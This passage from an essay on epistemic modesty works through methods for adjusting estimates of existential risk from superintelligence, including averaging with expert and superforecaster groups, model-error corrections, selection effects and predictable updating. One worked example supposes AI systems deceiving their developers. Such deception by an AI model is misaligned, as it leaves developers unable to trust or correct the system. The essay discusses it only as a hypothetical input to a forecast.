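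The share price of a large company passes this test. Anyone who knows the price is too low can profit by buying shares, which pushes the price up, so an amateur shouldn't expect to do better than the market. Yudkowsky thought the Bank of Japan failed the test. He believed its tight monetary policy was greatly reducing the country's growth. The officials responsible didn't bear that loss, and outsiders who saw the mistake couldn't make money by correcting it. The bank loosened its policy in 2013, and he regards the faster growth that followed as support for his view.

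His other main example is his partner's winter depression. Standard light boxes hadn't helped, and he couldn't find a study that had tried much more light. He put up more than a hundred bulbs at home and reports that they worked. He thinks such gaps persist when the people making decisions don't benefit from better ones, when those who know more can't convince those who decide, or when a system is stuck in a pattern that no one can leave on their own.

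These examples show that an outsider can sometimes be right for a good reason, but they don't show how often. In the Japanese case, Yudkowsky was siding with economists who had already criticised the bank, which is much easier than being right when every expert is wrong. The lighting case involved only one patient. He also chose both examples knowing how they had turned out.

Lewis's essay, which appeared the same autumn, answers this kind of argument. He accepts that expertise can be patchy. Public health experts, for example, know a lot about smoking but usually much less about nicotine. He points out, however, that a few specialists elsewhere probably do know about nicotine, and an outsider may need a lot of work to catch up with them. He also thinks bad incentives seldom make experts useless. A drug company wants studies that favour its product, but these are easier to produce if the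 drug works.

Critics also object that modest people are slow to recognise a moral catastrophe such as slavery, because they wait for their peers to change their minds. Lewis replies that modesty also stops people from following mistaken movements, which he thinks are more common, though he gives no count of either to support this impression.

Yudkowsky's incentive test is a way to judge people's reliability without settling the question they disagree about, so a moderately modest person can use it to decide how much weight experts deserve. The test conflicts with Lewis's strong form only if experts do badly on many questions and outsiders can tell which ones. Bad incentives are a reason to trust experts less, but an outsider who wants to replace their answer still has to explain why the new one is likely to be better.

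Lewis doubts that even the best contrarians can do this reliably. He compares them to venture capitalists, whose bets succeed more often than chance but still usually fail. Suppose 5% of outsiders' bold claims against a consensus are right, but 30% of one unusually good contrarian's are. When that person attacks a consensus, your confidence in it should fall from perhaps 95% to 70%. The contrarian should also put 70% on the consensus for decisions that can't wait, but keep investigating, since a 30% chance of overturning it may be well worth the effort.

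## Applying modesty to an estimate of AI risk

Suppose two people have carefully studied the arguments about superintelligence. The pessimist's own estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe, if someone builds it, is 90%, and the optimist's is 0.1%. Both accept that they could be wrong and that well-informed people disagree with them. They could adjust their estimates for this in several ways, some of which would change the estimates much more than others.

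### Averaging with a group

The simplest method is to average your own estimate with a group's. If the pessimist gives 20% of the weight to their own estimate of 90% and the rest to AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, the arithmetic mean is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%. Averaging log-odds instead gives 0.2 × 2.20 + 0.8 × (−2.94) = −1.92, which is a probability of 13%. The optimist's estimate rises to 4% with the arithmetic mean and to 2.3% with log-odds.

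Keeping a 20% weight on one's own estimate is much less modest than the strong modesty Lewis defends, under which both people would estimate about 5%. A 20% weight suits someone who thinks their own study of the question is worth a quarter as much as the whole group's opinion.

The choice of group matters more than the exact weight:

| Group | Group's estimate | Pessimist, log-odds | Pessimist, mean | Optimist, log-odds | Optimist, mean |
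|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety specialists, 2026 | 25% | 39% | 38% | 9.4% | 20% |
| Good Judgment superforecasters, given AGI by 2070 | 6% | 15% | 23% | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 13% | 22% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Tournament superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 1.8% | 18% | 0.29% | 0.32% |

Averaging in log-odds can give the pessimist an adjusted estimate anywhere from 1.8% to 39%. With AI researchers as the comparison group, doubling the weight the pessimist gives their own estimate only raises the result from 13% to 29%.

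Two of the rows are for superforecasters, and their estimates differ mostly because they were asked different questions. The 0.38% estimate covers only extinction and accounts for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence this century, so averaging it with an estimate of existential risk given superintelligence would mix answers to different questions. None of the four groups answered exactly the question that the pessimist and the optimist are asking, but the 0.38% is the worst match.

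People may also be tempted to defer to whichever group gives the answer they prefer. Choosing the group before looking up its estimate helps prevent this, as does splitting the weight among several groups. If the specialists, the AI researchers and the Good Judgment superforecasters share the 80% weight equally, the pessimist's estimate becomes 28% using the arithmetic mean and 20% using log-odds, while the optimist's becomes 9.6% and 3.9%, respectively. An equal split is defensible because the Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on resolved questions.

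### One forecaster's two attempts

The blogger Liam Robins has published this kind of adjustment twice, with very different results. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (2025), Robins first estimated a 30.63% chance that AI would doom humanity by 2040. Robins then multiplied this by 0.75 because earlier prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters gave low estimates, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed calm. The result was 2.76%.

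The three multipliers together come to 0.09, so, as a commenter pointed out, the result could never exceed 9%, even for someone certain of doom. The method also fails for low estimates, because deference should move an estimate towards the group's whether it starts above or below. It would instead cut the optimist's 0.1% to 0.009%, although the superforecasters the optimist was meant to be deferring to said 0.12%. Robins called the multipliers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, not the probability, and applying them to the odds gives 3.8%.

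The group was also a poor choice to defer to. The 0.12% came from the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, and another commenter noted that the organisers had recruited them for their scepticism, so deferring to them was bound to produce a low estimate.

A year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins called the multipliers a mistake and took a weighted mean instead. The own estimate was now 42.22%. Superforecasters, whose latest median was 0.88% by 2050, got 60% of the weight:

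0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%.

The old multipliers would have turned 42.22% into less than 4%, so nearly all of the rise came from the change of method. Robins admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that the averaging could have been done on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the log-odds with the same inputs and weights gives 4.9%. The superforecasters' 0.88% also covers only events that kill at least a tenth of humanity, so it leaves out takeovers that kill fewer people.

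Robins no longer counted AI developers' calm as evidence, partly because they were no longer calm. By the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress. An estimate adjusted for other people's views has to change when those people change their minds, even if your own unadjusted estimate stays the same.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

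A person can also doubt their own reasoning without knowing what anyone else thinks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument is sound. Writing D for the catastrophe and r for the probability that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(D) = P(D | sound) × r + P(D | unsound) × (1 − r).

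In their example, a scientific report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so you think there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and that even if it does, the chance of a disaster is only one in a thousand. The overall chance of a disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

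Suppose the pessimist thinks their argument has a 60% chance of being sound and would put the risk at 10% if it weren't. Their adjusted estimate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%. The same adjustment raises the optimist's estimate from 0.1% to 4.1%. The table varies both the chance that the argument is sound and the fallback, which is the risk if it isn't.

| Chance the argument is sound | Pessimist, fallback 10% | Optimist, fallback 10% | Pessimist, fallback 40% | Optimist, fallback 40% |
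|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 1.1% | 85% | 4.1% |
| 60% | 58% | 4.1% | 70% | 16% |
| 30% | 34% | 7.0% | 55% | 28% |

The optimist's result is almost exactly the fallback multiplied by the chance of a flaw, so their original 0.1% has little effect on it. Anyone who publishes a very low estimate therefore needs to explain why the risk would still be low if their main argument failed. For example, with a 1% chance of a flaw and a fallback of only 1%, Thorstad's extremely low estimate of 0.00002% rises to 0.01%, about 500 times higher.

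An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the estimate we fall back on if an argument is unsound shouldn't just be the opposite of what it implied. Ord and colleagues describe a particle collider that ran for five years on the basis of a safety report before two researchers noticed a gap in the report. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been around to observe the Earth's destruction. When the researchers fixed the gap, they still found that the risk was tiny.

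To estimate r, the paper recommends asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly, and whether the calculations are right. Calculation errors occur in about 1–2% of hospital drug doses, and one check of papers in two leading journals found flaws in roughly 11% of the statistical results. Arguments about AI involve little arithmetic, though, so most of the doubt is about the theory and the model. The pessimist might be 75% sure that highly capable systems tend to seek power and, if they do, 80% sure of having an adequate account of how companies will build and deploy such systems. Multiplying the two gives the 60% used above.

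A second argument helps if it would still hold if the first failed. One safety study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any microscopic black holes would evaporate. It also argued that they would lose their electric charge only if physicists had misunderstood something else as well, and that even stable, uncharged ones would have destroyed stars that we can still see. If the pessimist had two independent arguments, each 60% likely to be sound and each implying a 90% risk, the chance that both were unsound would be 16%, and the pessimist's estimate would be 77%. Most arguments for high AI risk share assumptions about how AI systems acquire goals, so a second one usually adds less than this.

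If your fallback is to believe what the AI researchers believe, adjusting for self-doubt is the same as taking a weighted arithmetic mean of your estimate and theirs, with r as the weight on yours. An r of 20% and a fallback of 5% give the pessimist 22%, as before. Someone who first cuts 90% to 58% for possible error and then averages the 58% with the researchers' 5%, using the same 20% weight, gets 16%. That may count the same doubt twice, because other people's disagreement is one of the main reasons to think that the argument contains an error.

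### Correcting for which arguments you hear

Sempere's *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* gives reasons to lower high estimates even when you can't refute the arguments behind them. A small, clever community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, and he knows of no group that has worked as hard on counterarguments. He quotes a discussion in Samotsvety, a group he belongs to, that compares the situation to Christian apologetics. Apologists have an answer to every common objection, partly because people who find the religion implausible seldom spend their careers refuting it. Likewise, an engineer who thinks AI risk is nonsense works on something else. A newcomer who argues with the specialists will therefore probably lose, even if the specialists are wrong.

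The same imbalance would exist if the danger were real, since real dangers also attract people who study them. The Samotsvety discussion concedes that defenders of evolution had similar resources against creationists. So the imbalance isn't evidence against the conclusion, but it is a reason to look for the missing replies and to put less trust in the feeling of having heard the winning side. It also weakens a common reason for dismissing critics, which is that they have answered the arguments badly. A commenter discussing *But have they engaged with the arguments?* takes such critics less seriously, but people who lose interest after an hour will answer badly even if a good answer exists.

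Sempere also distrusts the social setting in which people come to worry about AI. He has noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried about it, and he thinks a rationality camp he was involved in made young people too receptive to unusual ideas by separating them from their normal lives. Isolation makes people agree with those around them whether or not they are right, so their agreement is weak evidence.

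His other main objection is to long chains of reasoning with imprecise concepts. Many early arguments were about AI designs unlike today's, and he isn't sure which of the old worries still apply. He accepts that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous, but doubts we can infer much from this about near-future systems. That doubt matters less for an estimate that assumes superintelligence, because a superintelligent AI would already be close to the powerful systems the argument describes.

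Sempere puts the risk at about 10% and thinks estimates of 70–80% or more within our lifetimes are probably wrong. But he gives only a 40% chance that people will be able to build advanced power-seeking AI by 2070. If all of his 10% comes from such systems and covers the same period, his estimate of the risk once they are feasible is 25%. A conditional estimate of 70% would therefore be much closer to his view than a comparison with his 10% suggests.

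He offers no formula for the size of the discount. One rough method is to count only part of how far the arguments have moved you. Someone who started at 4% and reached 90% has multiplied their odds by 216. If they count only half of that movement on the log-odds scale, they multiply their odds by about 15 and arrive at 38%. An optimist who also started at 4% but fell to 0.1% after hearing mostly reassuring arguments, perhaps from colleagues at an AI company, would move back up to 0.6%.

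Some people apply the discount to the specialists instead of to themselves. They find the specialists' arguments persuasive, arrive at a fairly high estimate, and then mark it down for reasons like Sempere's, often to somewhere near 5%. Cutting the specialists' median of 25% to 5% implies that specialists overstate the odds more than sixfold. Few people who do this explain why the discount should be that large. If the practice became common, it would also reward specialists for exaggerating.

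### Pressures towards low numbers

Social pressure can lower estimates too. A commenter under *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalls feeling uneasy about answering 65% in an earlier survey, because reputable colleagues would probably say 10% and the commenter feared making the community look weird. The commenter answered honestly anyway, but others may have given lower numbers than they believed.

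Writers may also publish the lowest figure that supports their conclusion, because it is the easiest to defend. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* accuses effective altruists of repeatedly understating AI risk in public. In 2017, for example, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at 1–10%, while most respondents from leading safety organisations in Bensinger's 2021 survey put a similar risk above 10%. The commenter adds that readers who see only a writer's lower bound will treat it as the estimate.

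Nobody has measured the pressures in either direction well enough to say which is stronger. They probably vary by workplace. A safety researcher in the Bay Area has more reason to lower their estimate, while an engineer whose colleagues laugh at the subject has more reason to raise it.

### Expecting to be more worried later

Many people become more worried about AI when they try a new system, even if it is no better than they had expected. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith argues that they should have been more worried beforehand. Your probability today should equal the average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. If that average is higher than your current probability, your current probability is too low.

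His example uses GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose you think it has an 80% chance of being "scary smart". You will put the risk of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But while the system is still abstract, you might guess that you would say only 20% after seeing a scary one, which gives 18% today.

The error in this example is in the 20%, which is a conditional estimate, so the same error could easily affect estimates of the risk given superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks he made this kind of error himself. His original 5% implied a risk of only 8% if people could build the dangerous systems, and he realised that, facing such a machine, he would be "more than 8% scared". This helps explain why he later raised his estimate to over 10%.

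The rule limits both the optimist's and the pessimist's estimates. Suppose the optimist sees a 30% chance that, within five years, AI systems will deceive their developers in ways that would raise the optimist's estimate to 5%. Even if the estimate would otherwise fall to zero, it should be at least 0.3 × 5% = 1.5% today. Suppose the pessimist sees a 30% chance of progress in alignment that would lower their estimate to 40%. Even if they would otherwise become certain of catastrophe, their estimate today should be at most 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 100% = 82%.

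More generally, you should give at most a 1/x chance to your probability ever growing x-fold. The optimist can allow at most a 1% chance that their estimate of catastrophe will ever reach 10%. The pessimist, who gives survival a 10% chance, can allow at most a one-in-nine chance of ever thinking survival 90% likely.

The rule constrains only the average of future changes, so you can still predict their likely direction. In an example Carlsmith borrows from Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. After a mile you will see a sign if there is no waterfall. You will probably see no sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%. That predictable rise is reasonable because it is balanced by the 20% chance that you see the sign and your risk falls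 to zero.

Just as the risk given a waterfall stays at 10% throughout, an estimate of the risk given superintelligence needn't change as superintelligence gets closer. If you expect your estimate to rise merely because progress continues as you predicted, your current estimate is too low.

Ben Garfinkel, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, expects greater clarity to move people the other way. When you first hear of a possible threat to humanity, you might reasonably give it a 10% probability, and you should then think there is about a 90% chance that understanding it better would make you less worried. This also fits the rule. If clarity has a 90% chance of lowering your estimate to 1% and a 10% chance of raising it to 91%, the average is still 10%, so expecting to be reassured is no reason to lower your estimate now.

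The rule also assumes that your later judgment will be at least as good as your present one. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying, who shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash just because they know they will think one much more likely once they are on the plane. He usually trusts his future self about AI, because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgment call. He also finds that his worry varies from day to day, without new evidence, depending on which arguments are on his mind.

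People also shouldn't keep an old estimate for the sake of consistency. If someone once put the risk at 0.00002% and now finds 20% plausible, their earlier estimate implied at most a one-in-a-million chance of such a jump. It is more likely that the earlier estimate was careless. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and adopting the better estimate, and he gives the same advice to people who were nearly certain of doom and now see signs of hope.

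### Numbers that are already adjusted

Adjusting for disagreement is harder when other people's published estimates already include such adjustments, because averaging those estimates counts some opinions twice, as Charlie counted Adam's. *EA Concepts* points out that one of those opinions may be your own. If someone has moved towards your view before telling you theirs, you will move too little towards them.

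Giving Robins and the superforecasters equal weight means averaging the superforecasters' estimate with Robins's own estimate of 42.22%, which gives 21.6%. Using Robins's adjusted estimate of 17.42% instead gives 9.2%, but the superforecasters already have 60% of the weight in that figure, so they end up with 80% of the total weight instead of half.

A reader can make this correction only if the writer says whether the estimate has already been adjusted. A respondent to *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* did, labelling an answer of about 4% as an "all-things-considered belief", which is an adjusted estimate. Survey answers almost never come with such labels. A commenter under *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* doubts that most AI researchers' answers are probabilities they have thought through, adjusted or not.

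The remedy is to publish both figures with enough detail for someone else to undo the adjustment. The pessimist could write: "Given superintelligence, I put existential catastrophe at 90% from the arguments alone. I act on 22%, an arithmetic mean with 80% of the weight on AI researchers' median of 5%." Anyone pooling estimates should use the 90%, and anyone predicting how the pessimist would bet should use the 22%. If a source gives one number without saying which kind it is, a cautious analyst can give it less weight or calculate the result both ways.

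### Can modesty weaken a sound argument?

A pessimist might object that if the case for a 90% risk is sound, other people's doubts can't make it less so. That is true, and in the model-error formula the probability given a sound argument stays at 90%. Modesty changes r, the pessimist's confidence that the argument is sound. Feeling sure of the argument doesn't show that it is sound, because people with bad arguments feel sure too, and the optimist could make the same objection in defence of 0.1%.

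A high r is reasonable when someone can check the argument by a method that catches errors, or can explain what the people who reject it have missed. Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof, but nobody can do that for a forecast about superintelligence. Explaining what others have missed is more realistic, but it takes work. Gowers writes that he used to dismiss the danger for reasons that specialists had long ago answered. He knew that many intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought about the subject much less than about climate change, so he began reading the arguments instead of adopting anyone's number.

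The formula also limits how far modesty can lower a high estimate. If an argument implies a 90% risk and has a 20% chance of being sound, the risk is at least 18%, however safe things would be if the argument were unsound. Getting below 1% would require giving the argument no more than about a 1% chance of being sound. Experts' estimates range from under 1% to over 90%, and their disagreement can't justify that much confidence that the argument fails.
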